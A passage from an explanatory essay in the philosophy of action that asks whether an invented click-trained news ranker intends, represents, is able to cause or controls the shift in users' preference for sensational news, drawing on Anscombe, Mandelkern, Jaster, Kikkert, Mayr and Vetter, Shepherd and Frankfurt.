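# Control and knowledge when AI systems cause outcomes they do not represent

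## What do control, intention and representation mean here?

A trained AI system can reliably change something in the world even though nobody gave it that change as a goal and nothing inside it stands for the change. Recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a person sees next, are an example. Their developers train them to attract clicks or viewing time, and what users want may shift in the process. Whether such a system *controls* what it changes is partly a question about machines, but also an old question in the philosophy of action, which studies how doing something differs from merely bringing it about.

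In an invented example, a news company runs a feed ranker, a program that scores the available articles for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Engineers trained it only to raise clicks, by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights). It has no variable for what users prefer. Training could have produced either of two policies, or rules for which articles go to whom. Policy A is balanced. It earns 100 clicks per 1,000 items shown and leaves 30% of users preferring sensational news. Policy B is sensational. It earns 130 clicks per 1,000 items shown and raises that share to 60%. Training selects B because it earns more clicks, without taking into account either policy's effect on users' preferences.

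### Four relations to an outcome

Under policy B the ranker *causes* the 60%, in the sense that the share would have been 30% under policy A. Strictly, B accounts for 30 percentage points of that share, and the numbers do not measure what users would prefer with no ranker at all. Little is required to be a cause in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that, in a very broad sense, anything that enters into causal relations acts on other things, and that agency of this kind is almost everywhere.

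*Foreseeing* an outcome and *intending* it are more demanding, and they come apart. The usual illustration is a pair of bombers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* uses to explain a moral principle credited to Thomas Aquinas: it can be permissible to cause as a side effect a harm that one may not cause as a means. The terror bomber kills civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees, with equal certainty, that the same number of civilians will die. Both cause the deaths and both foresee them, but only the terror bomber intends them. For the tactical bomber they are a side effect: an outcome an agent causes that is neither its goal nor a means to its goal, whether or not the agent foresees it. (The last clause matters for the ranker, which foresees nothing about preferences.)

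Users who have come to prefer sensational news presumably click on more of it, so the shift in taste may itself produce some of the 130 clicks. The shift would then be on the causal path to the goal, but that alone would not make it a means in the bomber's sense, since the terror bomber drops his bombs *because* the deaths will weaken the enemy. Tests of intention are needed to tell whether anything comparable could be true of a ranker.

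Everyday judgement is a poor guide to what an agent intended. Joshua Knobe's experiments, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed that people more readily say an agent brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one workman. If the diversion saves five people, the death looks like a side effect. If it saves a rare wildflower, some will say that the agent intended the death, though the causal structure is the same. People who dislike sensational news may likewise be too quick to say that the ranker intended to promote it.

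A system *represents* an outcome when it has an internal state that carries information about the outcome and its decisions use that state. Suppose the engineers attach a forecasting module to the ranker. Each week the module correctly predicts the 60% share and writes the prediction to a log file that the rest of the program never reads. The system does not represent the share, because none of its decisions use the prediction. If another part of the program used the forecast, say to decide how many sensational articles to keep in stock, the system would represent the share but still not aim at it.

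### One act under several descriptions

A person can do one thing on purpose and, in the same movement, do something else that is not on purpose. Anscombe (1957) gave this idea its modern form in *Intention*, with the example of a man pumping water into the cistern of a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison and told him so. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, replenishing the supply and poisoning the inhabitants. He is also contracting muscles whose names he may not know, casting an odd shadow on a rockery and beating out a rhythm with the clicks of the pump.

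Anscombe sorts these descriptions by asking "Why?", meant as a request for a reason. The man is moving his arm to pump water, pumping water to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people who drink from it. Each answer redescribes what he is doing, and his action is intentional under every description in the chain. If asked why he is beating out that rhythm, however, he may answer "I was not aware I was doing that". The question then does not apply, and his action is not intentional under that description.

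In a variant closer to the tactical bomber case, the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. Anscombe holds that this reply also does not mark the action as intentional, though she questions whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. The man's knowledge of the poison makes no difference to his pumping, but he would presumably not drink from a tap in that house. Since he uses what he knows in some other decisions, he represents the deaths he is indifferent to.

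In an example from Donald Davidson, someone flips a switch, which turns on a light, and the light alerts a burglar outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses this example to explain what Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect, in which an intentional action can also be described by its consequences. The person therefore alerted the burglar, though unwittingly. On Davidson's view, a bodily movement is an action only if it is intentional under some description.

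"Ranking articles", "raising clicks" and "spreading a taste for sensational news" likewise describe one run of one program. If the ranker raises clicks intentionally, the accordion effect applies, and it changes preferences unintentionally. If it does nothing intentionally, the effect does not apply, and the ranker changes preferences only in the way a fire burns a log. The ranker could also fall between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard theory of intentional action is compatible with more basic kinds of agency, including kinds that need no mental representations. Calling the ranker an agent therefore leaves open whether it intends anything.

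An agent can be responsible for an action under descriptions it did not have in mind. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching text that reprints the pump passage, adds that holding people responsible requires asking whether they knew, *or should have known*, that a given description was true of what they were doing. In the ranker's case, those people may be its developers.

### What it takes to represent something

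Machine-learning engineers and philosophers use the word "representation" for different things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the engineering sense as an internal encoding that a model can operate on. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that this usage is now so broad that it no longer picks out a useful kind. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort uses of the word in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels: states that carry information, states whose information a system could use, and states whose information it does use. At the first level, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker, Lange and colleagues doubt that any single definition would satisfy even everyone in their own group. The definition given above belongs to the third level.

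The ranker shows why carrying information is too weak a condition for representation. The standard measure is mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a coin toss had decided between policies A and B. The share of users preferring sensational news would then be 30% or 60% with even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. Anyone who can read the policy off the ranker's weights knows the share, so no uncertainty remains, and the weights carry the full 1 − 0 = 1 bit about it. The ranker also uses those weights to make its decisions. Even so, the weights help cause the users' taste without representing it.

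So "use" has to mean use of the information, not just of the thing that carries it. In Yetman's example, a walker who steers by a map of Toronto uses its information about the streets, but a walker who soaks up spilled milk with it does not. The map also carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but it does not represent that, because nothing the walker does has to do with ink. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for representing a feature: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The ranker uses its weights, but not the information they carry about user preferences.

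Suppose the same ranker estimates the chance that the user will click on each article and uses these estimates to rank the articles. As the user's tastes shift, the estimates for sensational articles rise. The estimates then correlate with the user's preferences and affect the ranking, so it is harder to say whether the ranker represents those preferences.

This is an instance of the disjunction problem, which comes from an argument by Jerry Fodor. If dogs usually trigger a certain brain state, and horses in poor light trigger it too, the correlation alone does not determine whether the state is about dogs or about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. Landau and Keren appeal to function. They hold that what a state represents depends on what evolution, learning or design shaped it to do, and on how later parts of the system use it. On that view, the ranker's estimate is about clicks because training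 kept it for predicting clicks and the ranking step uses it as a prediction of clicks. The stipulation that the ranker has no variable for preferences relies on an answer of this kind. Someone who thinks correlation plus causal influence is enough for representation will accept it less readily.

Real neural networks are harder to assess because nobody wrote their variables in by hand, so researchers have to look for them. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property from the network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on how AI models work internally, notes that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, and that later layers of the network may never use what the probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image-processing networks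 that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain internal states with high accuracy, yet replacing those states no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding states flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A successful probe therefore shows at most that the information condition is met, while the disagreement is about the use condition.

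### Having control, exercising it, and knowing how

Controlling an outcome takes more than causing it, even when the outcome is one the agent wants. Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused what would satisfy it, but he did not loosen his grip intentionally. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt, is that nothing was guiding the movement while it happened. The climber's hands would not have opened differently if the rope had been stickier. What else control consists in is contested. Some theories measure it against the agent's intentions, and others by how far the outcome varies with what the agent does.

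Having control also differs from exercising it. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal has control over whether the car stops throughout the lesson, but exercises it only if she brakes. The ranker exercises whatever control it has over its users' preferences every time it fills a feed. Whether it possesses control over them is less obvious, because after training the weights hold only policy B, and it is the developer, rather than the ranker, who can go back to policy A.

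Knowledge divides in a similar way, into knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. Knowing that is a relation to a true proposition, such as that policy B leaves 60% of users preferring sensational news. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how is an ability and not a stock of truths. Stanley and Williamson challenged that distinction in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. In the standard counterexample, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, an instructor points at a swimmer and truly says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes this but may still not know how to swim. Defenders reply that the pupil has to know the way under a practical mode of presentation, a notion that many critics find obscure.

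Ryle's contrast between a clown and a clumsy person is more useful for understanding the ranker. Both tumble, but only the clown does so on purpose, using knowledge of how to tumble. An engineer who has read a user survey may know that policy B produces the 60% but not know how to lower it without losing clicks. The ranker produces the 60% day after day but uses no information about it. In this it resembles the clumsy person, except that the clumsy person could not be relied on to repeat the tumble.

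Two questions follow. Does the ranker control the 60%? And who would have to know what for that to be true?

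## Can an agent be able to do something it cannot do on purpose?

People usually control only what they are able to do, so ability is a natural place to start in asking whether the ranker controls the 60%. Under policy B the ranker reliably leaves more of its users preferring sensational news. It could not set out to do this, because it does not represent their preferences. Is it still able to shift those preferences, or does the shift just happen when the program runs?

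The answer depends partly on what "able" means. Mele (2003), in *Agents' abilities*, distinguishes the simple ability to do something from the ability to do it intentionally, and adds a more reliable kind of ability that goes with promising to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains simple ability with a fair die. Anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one, in the sense that people are able to do whatever they actually do, but nobody can roll one on purpose. Someone who sets the die down with the six facing up has an *intentional ability* to show a six, because she can do it by trying. Both people have the simple ability, but the one who rolls has only a *non-intentional ability*, which is the ability to do something but not on purpose.

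A system can produce an outcome reliably enough for someone to promise it, even if the system doesn't intend it. While policy B runs, for example, the news company could safely promise an advertiser that more readers will come to prefer sensational news, because the ranker would cause that change.

People are able to do some things that they could never do on purpose. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, borrows an example from David Löwenstein. A practised reader who walks past a street sign reads it without meaning to. She is good at reading signs *unintentionally*, which a small child cannot do at all, but she could not do it on purpose, because her reading would then be intentional. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, gives an example that depends less on wording. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will attend to his breathing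 and it will stop being normal. It is harder to say what makes David able to do this, and whether the same is true of a ranker.

### What an agent would do if it tried

A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and a ball has the *specific* ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. At home, miles from any court, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the *general* one. Likewise, while the company's site is down for maintenance, the ranker has at most a general ability to shift anyone's preferences.

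"General" can also mean that an agent could succeed in a wide range of circumstances, and Simon Kittle has argued that this sense should be kept separate from the one in the tennis example. A player who can serve only in still air on a good court keeps her general ability when she is at home, but it covers few circumstances. The ranker's power might be similarly narrow. Policy B shifts the tastes of this company's users, but it might not change the tastes of people who open a feed only to check exchange rates.

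According to the conditional analysis, the oldest theory of ability, from David Hume and G. E. Moore, an agent is able to do X if and only if it would do X if it tried. This gets most ordinary cases right. But a good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, though she was presumably able to make it. A defender can reply that the analysis concerns specific ability, which she lacked on that stroke, and that she kept her general ability to sink such putts.

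Keith Lehrer's counterexample is harder to answer. Someone offers him a bowl of round red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so he is unable to take one even though the conditional is true of him. Donald Davidson proposed replacing "tried to" with "had desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not help, because the aversion also keeps Lehrer from having such a desire.

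The ranker cannot try to shift preferences either, but its obstacle is the lack of any state that could be about preferences, not an aversion. On the standard reading, such a conditional is true if the ranker succeeds in the possible situation most like the actual one in which it does try. In that situation, an engineer must have given the program a variable for preferences and a goal concerning them. The altered program might well succeed, since policy B would already shift preferences. The conditional would then be true because of what a different program would do, which is a poor reason to credit this one with an ability.

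In 2017 Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan proposed a looser version, the act conditional analysis. An agent is able to do X if there is some action available to it, not necessarily X, such that it would do X if it tried to do that action. Suppose the wires for a lift's second- and third-floor buttons are crossed. If Susie tries to go to the second floor she will arrive at the third, and if she tries to go to the third she will arrive at the second. She is able to get to the second floor, but only by trying to go to the third. David is able to breathe normally because he will do so if he tries to do something else, such as play the piano.

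The ranker's case has the same structure, with raising clicks in place of playing the piano. On the act conditional analysis, the ranker is therefore able to shift preferences, provided that it counts as trying to raise clicks. Mandelkern faces a similar doubt about a comatose patient, who breathes without trying to do anything. One response is to define trying so broadly that even the patient tries, but Mandelkern leaves open whether this is satisfactory. The ranker would presumably count as trying under that definition too, but we would probably learn little about the ranker from that.

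The analysis also does not explain why taking a red sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer, and "available" is already close to "able". It also yields readings that nobody seems to hear. Suppose one of ten buttons engages an autopilot and Jim does not know which. The chance that he can engage it is 0.1 if we think of him pressing some button, and 1 if we think of there being a button that would work. But if the available actions are pressing buttons in pairs, the analysis gives 0.5, which is not a natural answer. Mandelkern accepts that this is a real challenge and suggests that people divide up actions only as coarsely or as finely as possible.

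### Does a fluke show ability?

Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. He also said that he could never remember how to spell "seize", guessed each time, and was right half the time. In Kenny's view, he was not able to spell the word even when he got it right. This is the control principle, on which an agent is able to do something only if the agent has it under control, so a fluke shows no ability. The success principle is the opposite claim that whoever does something was able to do it.

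Kenny's cases were meant to refute the idea that ability is a kind of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, so if ability were possibility, every fluke would show an ability. Kenny also argued that the two follow different logical rules. If it is possible that one thing or another happens, then at least one of them is possible, but ability doesn't work this way. Given a pack of cards, Kenny could pick out a card that was either red or black on request, but he could not pick out a red one on request or a black one on request.

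Mandelkern defends the success principle by asking how likely it is that someone is able to do something. Susie, a five-year-old, throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. She will throw at 3 pm. It seems that she might be able to hit the bullseye then, and the natural answer to how likely it is that she will be able to is 0.1%. But everyone is certain that Susie has no real control over where the dart goes. If ability required control, everyone should also be certain that she is unable to hit the bullseye, and the answer should be zero.

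People who answer 0.1% seem to be giving the chance that Susie can hit the bullseye, rather than the chance that she *will*. Mandelkern tests this with a case in which the two chances differ. If there is only a 50% chance that Susie throws at all, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it seems to stay at 0.1%. He also asked about a basketball player who makes one free throw in ten and had a one in five chance of coming on to take one. A Hindi speaker gave 10% for the sentence meaning that she was able to make the shot and 2% for the sentence meaning that she made it.

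The positive argument rests on a law of probability: if one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. In Mandelkern's cases,

P(able to do X) ≥ P(tries to do X and does X),

which is what one would expect if trying and succeeding entails being able. In most of them he finds something more exact:

P(able to do X) = P(does X | tries to do X).

He treats the equation as a default with exceptions, such as David's breathing. He thinks someone about to draw a card blind has a 50% chance of being able to draw a red one. On his view, "She can draw a red card" is therefore too uncertain to assert, but that doesn't make it false.

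Some defenders of control say that calling someone able presupposes that she has control, just as "Will he miss another rent payment?" presupposes that he has missed one. Mandelkern replies that a question with a false presupposition sounds defective, and the question about Susie does not. He also considers whether the judgements are mistaken, as many judgements about probability are. People who commit the base-rate fallacy can see the error once someone explains it, but he knows of no explanation that would talk people out of the 0.1% judgement. His evidence is fairly thin, however, consisting of his own judgements, some informal polling and a few speakers of other languages. He has also changed his mind, since the 2017 paper described ability as a kind of guarantee that the action is within the agent's control.

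The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Mandelkern's claim is about specific ability, and nobody thinks one lucky throw gives Susie a general ability to hit bullseyes. He also allows that she has control in a very thin sense, because it is up to her whether to throw.

None of this settles much about the ranker, which regularly shifts preferences without ever trying to, whereas Susie tries and almost always fails. The version of the success principle that Mandelkern mainly defends applies to agents who try and succeed, so it does not cover the ranker. His equation does not apply either, because the probability that the ranker shifts preferences given that it tries is undefined if it never tries. Only the stronger principle, that doing something is enough for being able to do it whether or not one tried, implies that the ranker is able to shift preferences. Mandelkern thinks that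 his argument favours this principle as well, but the cases he uses to elicit the judgements are about people who try.

### What can replace the intention

Jaster's theory allows for abilities that involve no trying. It treats ability in general as success across enough possible situations. For abilities to act, this means that an agent has the ability to do X if and only if it does X in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do X. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate, and Susie's is about one in a thousand.

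The same formula covers general and specific ability because the context determines which situations are relevant. If we hold fixed that the tennis player is at home without a racket, her success rate is zero and she lacks the specific ability. If we hold only her training fixed and let her location vary, her success rate is high and she has the general ability. Ability also comes in degrees, which depend on how often the agent succeeds and, in many cases, on how well. The golfer can therefore miss a putt and still have the general ability, because a single miss hardly changes her success rate.

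The formula does not work for hearing, digesting or sweating, since nobody needs to intend to do these things. Jaster calls such abilities non-agentive. She replaces "when the agent intends it" with the presence of an *S-trigger*, which is anything to which doing X counts as a successful response. An agent has a non-agentive ability to do X if and only if it does X in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which an S-trigger for X is present. The S-trigger for smelling is an odour, for sweating it is the body's need to cool down, and for reading street signs unintentionally it is a street sign in view. A child just learning to read never responds to that last trigger, a more practised reader sometimes does, and a fluent one almost always does.

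Jaster is inclined to treat all abilities in this way. Actions succeed when they carry out the agent's intention, so an intention is another S-trigger. For readers who find it strange to call an intention a trigger, she offers a version without triggers. On this version, an agent has the ability to do X if it does X in enough of the relevant situations where doing X would count as a success.

A standard of success has therefore replaced the intention. Jaster describes abilities as dispositions to respond *successfully*. For the ranker, the obvious trigger is a user opening the feed. Showing that user articles they will click on counts as a success, at least by the standard applied in training, but it is much less clear that changing the user's taste does. Changing it reliably is not enough. Fair skin burns reliably in strong sun, and few people would call that an ability of the skin. The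 ranker may likewise have only a disposition to change users' tastes.

The shift in users' taste could count as a success because it may itself bring in some of the clicks. Or suppose the company's owners want readers who crave sensational news and keep the ranker for that purpose. By their standard, each change of taste would be a success. But the weights, articles and users would all be the same, so two identical rankers could differ in what they are able to do because their owners want different things. Jaster's examples do not settle whether this is acceptable. For sweating and digestion, at least, the standard seems to come from the body's needs and not from anyone's wishes.

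### Reliable success and adjustment

An agent that usually succeeds may still come close to failing. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, considers a translator working through a text sentence by sentence. If she had an independent 1% chance of a mistake on each of 100 sentences, her chance of getting the whole text right would be only about 37%. A flawless translation would then be partly luck, even though she seemed to exercise her ability on every sentence. Kikkert concludes that to exercise an ability an agent must succeed in *all* of the very nearest possible situations, not just in most of the nearby ones.

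She calls this kind of robustness *local control*. The other kind, *global availability*, depends on the range of circumstances in which the action is available to the agent. A learner driver may have local control when she parks, because she would still have managed it if the gap or the angle had been slightly different, but she lacks global availability because she could not park in most other places. Rolling a number below six with a fair die has global availability without local control. The action is available almost anywhere and succeeds five times in six, but a slightly different throw could easily have produced a six.

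Suppose policy B would still have left about 60% of users preferring sensational news if the available articles or the mix of users had been slightly different. The ranker then succeeds across the nearest situations, so it has local control over the shift in Kikkert's sense. How globally available the shift is depends on how other audiences would react. Neither of her two conditions requires an intention to produce the outcome.

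Whether a success counts as exercising an ability depends largely on which situations are nearest. In a case that Kikkert takes from Duncan Pritchard, the archer Artemis hits the one target in the field that her brother has not bewitched. She would have missed any other target, so her success looks fragile, yet it also looks like an exercise of her skill. Kikkert answers that the nearest situations are those at least as normal as the actual one for the task in question. On this view, Artemis exercised her ability to hit targets, but not an ability to hit them in bewitched surroundings. Nobody gave the ranker the task of changing tastes, so whoever asks whether it is able to change them has to supply the task.

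Robust success may not be enough for ability. A boulder pushed off a steep hill would also reach the bottom in all of the nearest situations, but it is not exercising an ability. Mayr and Vetter (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, think that theories of ability have focused on the start of an action, when the agent intends or tries, and the end, when it succeeds, and have neglected the middle. For example, a speaker with 45 minutes shortens her talk when she sees that time is running out. Her control over the talk consists largely in such adjustments, which her original intention did not specify.

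They illustrate the point with three archers. Anna, an expert, does everything right, but a late gust carries her arrow off the target. Bela, a novice, hits it by chance. Charlie, a professional, is fooling about with his bow and making random movements, and his arrow happens to hit. Only Anna exercised an ability to hit the target, and she is the only one who missed. So success is neither necessary nor sufficient for exercising an ability.

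According to Mayr and Vetter, an agent has the ability to do X only if it has two sorts of powers that work together. They use the word "powers" to avoid explaining abilities by further abilities. The first sort are powers to do X, or parts of X, in various ways and circumstances. The second are powers to monitor its progress, interrupt itself and weigh X against its other goals. A power to shoot and a power to watch the arrow are not enough if what the archer sees cannot change how she shoots next. This account requires more than Joshua Shepherd's theory of control, which they describe as a matter of repeatable success in varying circumstances.

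The example in their paper that most resembles the ranker comes from J. Adam Carter. He can annoy his father by raising an eyebrow, and one day he raises it at something on the news while his father is out. Carter's theory implies that he has exercised his ability to annoy his father. Mayr and Vetter disagree, because nothing he did was sensitive to his father's mood. By the same reasoning, he would not have exercised that ability even if his father had been sitting next to him and been annoyed.

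The ranker's users are always present, so the question is what it does when their tastes change. Suppose a school campaign puts some of them off sensational news and the share drops to 50%. An agent aiming at 60% would show them more of it, or try to win them back some other way. The ranker would show them less, because its estimates of their clicks on sensational articles would fall. It adjusts to clicks, whatever effect that has on preferences. On Mayr and Vetter's view, then, the ranker does not have the ability to shift preferences. But they consider only abilities to act and set simple ability aside, so the ranker could still have a non-intentional ability in Mele's sense.

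### The verdicts on the ranker

Mele's simple ability requires only that the outcome comes about once, and Kikkert's robustness requires only that it comes about dependably. Jaster's non-agentive abilities require only a pattern of success, but something has to make the outcome count as a success. The remaining accounts require the agent to try, intend or pursue something.

| Account | Must the agent try or intend? | Is the ranker able to shift preferences? |
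|---|---|---|
| Mele, simple ability | No | Yes |
| Mele, ability to do it intentionally | Yes | No |
| Conditional analysis | Yes, it must be what the agent would do on trying | Only by reference to an altered program |
| Act conditional analysis (Mandelkern) | Yes, but it may try to do something else | Yes, if raising clicks counts as trying |
| Jaster, agentive | Yes | No |
| Jaster, non-agentive | No | Only if the shift counts as a success |
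| Kikkert | No | Yes, with local control if small changes would not disturb the shift |
| Mayr and Vetter | Yes, it must pursue the outcome and adjust to it | No |

The verdicts all assume that the ranker is an agent and that shifting preferences is something it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for powers that relate agents to actions, so speaking French is an ability but understanding it is not. Someone who doubts that the ranker is an agent can still say that it is "able" to shift preferences, but Mandelkern shows that such a sentence can mean two different things.

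"This black hole is able to absorb that galaxy" means only that their properties and the laws of physics allow it. On this reading, the claim that the ranker is able to shift preferences is true but weak, because it means only that the program and its audience are such that tastes could change. "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" seems to be about what happens when somebody tries, since if there is a 70% chance that the elevator holds when someone loads it with that weight, there is a 70% chance that the sentence is true. The person who loads the elevator is the one who tries. On this second reading, the claim about the ranker describes what the company would achieve if it used the ranker to shift preferences.

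## Can an agent control an outcome it does not represent?

Even if the ranker can shift its users' tastes, it may not control them, because an agent can bring about what it wants and still lack control. *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) describes a batter, Frankie, who usually strikes out and in practice hits the tee more often than the ball. A film persuades him that he only needs to believe in himself. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. Frankie's intention caused the home run, but he did not exercise control in hitting it.

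Shepherd argues that Frankie lacked control because he could not do it again. If the ball had come in slightly faster or an inch higher, or if his muscles had been a little more tired, he would almost certainly have missed. An agent with control can carry out the same intention repeatedly, even when circumstances make it harder. Shepherd builds a theory of control on this idea, and it gives the best reason to deny that the ranker controls what its users want.

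### Control as a success rate

On Shepherd's view the content of an intention is a plan. A basketball player's plan might be to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge and make the shot. Her behaviour can match the plan perfectly or only approximate it. Shepherd therefore defines control relative to an intention I and a level of approximation L. An agent's degree of control is its success rate at reaching L across a large and well-selected set of possible circumstances in which it has I and attempts to carry it out:

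control = (circumstances in which the agent has I, attempts it and reaches L) ÷ (circumstances in which the agent has I and attempts it).

Suppose Bill intends to hit the bullseye in 100 such circumstances. He hits it in 11, lands within one inch in 46 and within five inches in 82. His control is 0.11 for a perfect match, 0.46 for a near miss and 0.82 for a rough approximation, although all three figures describe the same throws. Shepherd does not think any further number gives Bill's total control.

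The result also depends on which circumstances the set includes. In a later book, *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) imagines an agent whose success rate is 0.8 across one set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. He would keep the three rates separate, because an average could hide what makes the agent succeed or fail. A set is large enough when adding more cases hardly changes the rate. Whoever selects the set has to specify which features of the agent and the surroundings stay fixed and which vary.

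This is goal-relative control, which measures how reliably behaviour matches the content of an intention or other goal state. An agent can easily have it in some cases where control seems to be missing. In Mele and Paul Moser's example, Mike wins $20 if he throws anything but a double six with two fair dice. He intends to throw something else, and he throws a seven. His chance of success was 35 in 36, or about 97% (Shepherd puts it at 92%). Mele and Moser say that Mike has no control over which sides land face up, and so none over whether he avoids the double six. Shepherd disagrees. He compares Mike to a player who makes 92% of his free throws and sometimes misses after doing everything he could. He thinks reliability is the most we can require of either of them, though he admits that this sounds odd when applied to dice.

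### Why the ranker gets no score

Shepherd holds that control requires a goal. On his account, controlled behaviour serves a motivational state, such as an intention or a desire, which must represent the outcome and be able to help produce it. He therefore concludes in his 2021 book that an agent does not control an event if the agent's plan does not represent that event as furthering the plan.

The formula gives no score for the ranker's control over its users' preferences, which is different from a low score. Frankie's rate is close to zero because he fails in nearly all the circumstances where he intends a home run. The ranker does not intend anything about preferences in any circumstances, so its rate is zero divided by zero.

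Two more invented rankers each have a variable for users' preferences and a goal for that variable. One aims to have 60% of users prefer sensational news. The other aims for 30%, but a bug makes it show the same articles as the first, so both leave 60% of users preferring sensational news. If this happens across all the relevant circumstances, the first has a success rate of 1 and the second has a success rate of 0. The original ranker shows the same articles and also leaves 60% of users preferring sensational news, but nothing in it determines which of the two scores it should get.

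The circumstances in Shepherd's account need only be possible. Bill still has control over his darts while he is eating dinner, because we can consider circumstances in which he gets up and throws. A defender of the ranker's control could likewise consider circumstances in which the ranker intends to change preferences, but the score would then belong to an altered program, and Shepherd says that we must hold the agent's causal powers fixed in some principled way. The conditional analysis of ability faces the same difficulty.

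The ranker would still not control the 60% on Shepherd's account if it represented that figure, as it would if it used the forecast to manage its stock of articles, because the state has to represent the outcome as something to be brought about. Shepherd applies the same standard to people. In a case from Gilbert Harman, a sniper knows that his shot will alert the enemy, but he fires only to kill a soldier. Alerting the enemy was not part of his plan, so on Shepherd's account he did not do it intentionally. Shepherd says instead that the sniper *knowingly caused* the enemy to be alerted, and adds that we can blame people for what they knowingly cause.

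Perhaps the ranker controls preferences indirectly, by controlling which articles people see. Shepherd allows for indirect control, as when someone brings about a result in several steps. But under his definition, control depends on how often the agent produces the result when it has a plan that includes that result, and the ranker never has such a plan.

Shepherd's argument is convincing about success, since nothing can succeed or fail at a target it does not have. But it does not establish how much users' tastes depend on the ranker. Shepherd can accept that they depend on it heavily, because he distinguishes causal power from control. He also describes his project as building a useful notion of control that may depart from ordinary usage. Someone who wants to know how much users' tastes depend on what a ranker shows them could reasonably want a different notion.

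### Control without an intention

Kearns's one-page poster *Control* gives a definition that at first sight resembles Shepherd's. An agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if and only if the agent's pro-attitudes (wants, intentions and so on) non-deviantly cause it and make it probable to degree N. For example, a tightrope walker's intention to cross the rope causes him to cross and makes it probable that he will.

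Kearns's definition does not explicitly require the pro-attitude to be *about* the state of affairs. The sniper's intention to kill the soldier causes the enemy to be alerted and makes this nearly certain, so on a literal reading he controls the alerting too. If we grant the ranker a pro-attitude towards clicks, it controls its users' tastes in the same way. The word "non-deviantly" might exclude these cases, for instance if causation is deviant whenever the result does not come about as the agent planned, but Kearns leaves open what non-deviant causation is.

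He also distinguishes three ways control over an object can vary in degree. *Effectiveness* is how reliably the agent produces a result, *fineness* is how small a difference the agent can produce, and *extent* is how many states of affairs concerning the object the agent controls. Bill is fairly effective at putting darts within five inches of the bullseye, but he cannot place them finely.

If the ranker's audience is the object of control, the ranker's control is effective, since policy B dependably moves people towards sensational news. That control is not fine-grained, since training could have produced only two policies. Its extent is probably modest, because the ranker affects what people click on and what news they like but presumably not which football team they support. We can say all of this without mentioning the ranker's aims, so Kearns's three dimensions also suit difference-making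 control, which is the degree to which the outcome varies with what the agent does, whatever the agent aims at.

Harry Frankfurt approached control by starting with the simplest agents. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's idea of guidance as an alternative to theories that explain action by its mental causes. Frankfurt's 1978 argument, which the teaching slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out, begins with the observation that a spider is active when it walks but not when somebody drags it along. Frankfurt thinks this is the same contrast as that between a person raising her arm and someone else lifting it. An explanation of the contrast therefore cannot rely on faculties or concepts that apply only to people.

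Frankfurt's own explanation relies on correction. In a passage that Carter quotes, Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. To count as action, the behaviour must also be guided by the agent and not just by some mechanism inside the agent. The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but the person does not guide it. Guidance does not require constant activity. A driver coasting downhill may do nothing because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to steer or brake.

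The spider example makes it plausible that an agent can have control without anything like a human intention, but it does not show that an agent can have control without representation. A spider that shifts its weight when a thread sags presumably uses some internal state that tracks the thread, which is enough to represent the thread under the definition used here. Compensation also has to serve some end, which for the spider is keeping its walk on course. If guidance is the right idea, we need to find out what the ranker keeps on course.

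### From actions to their effects

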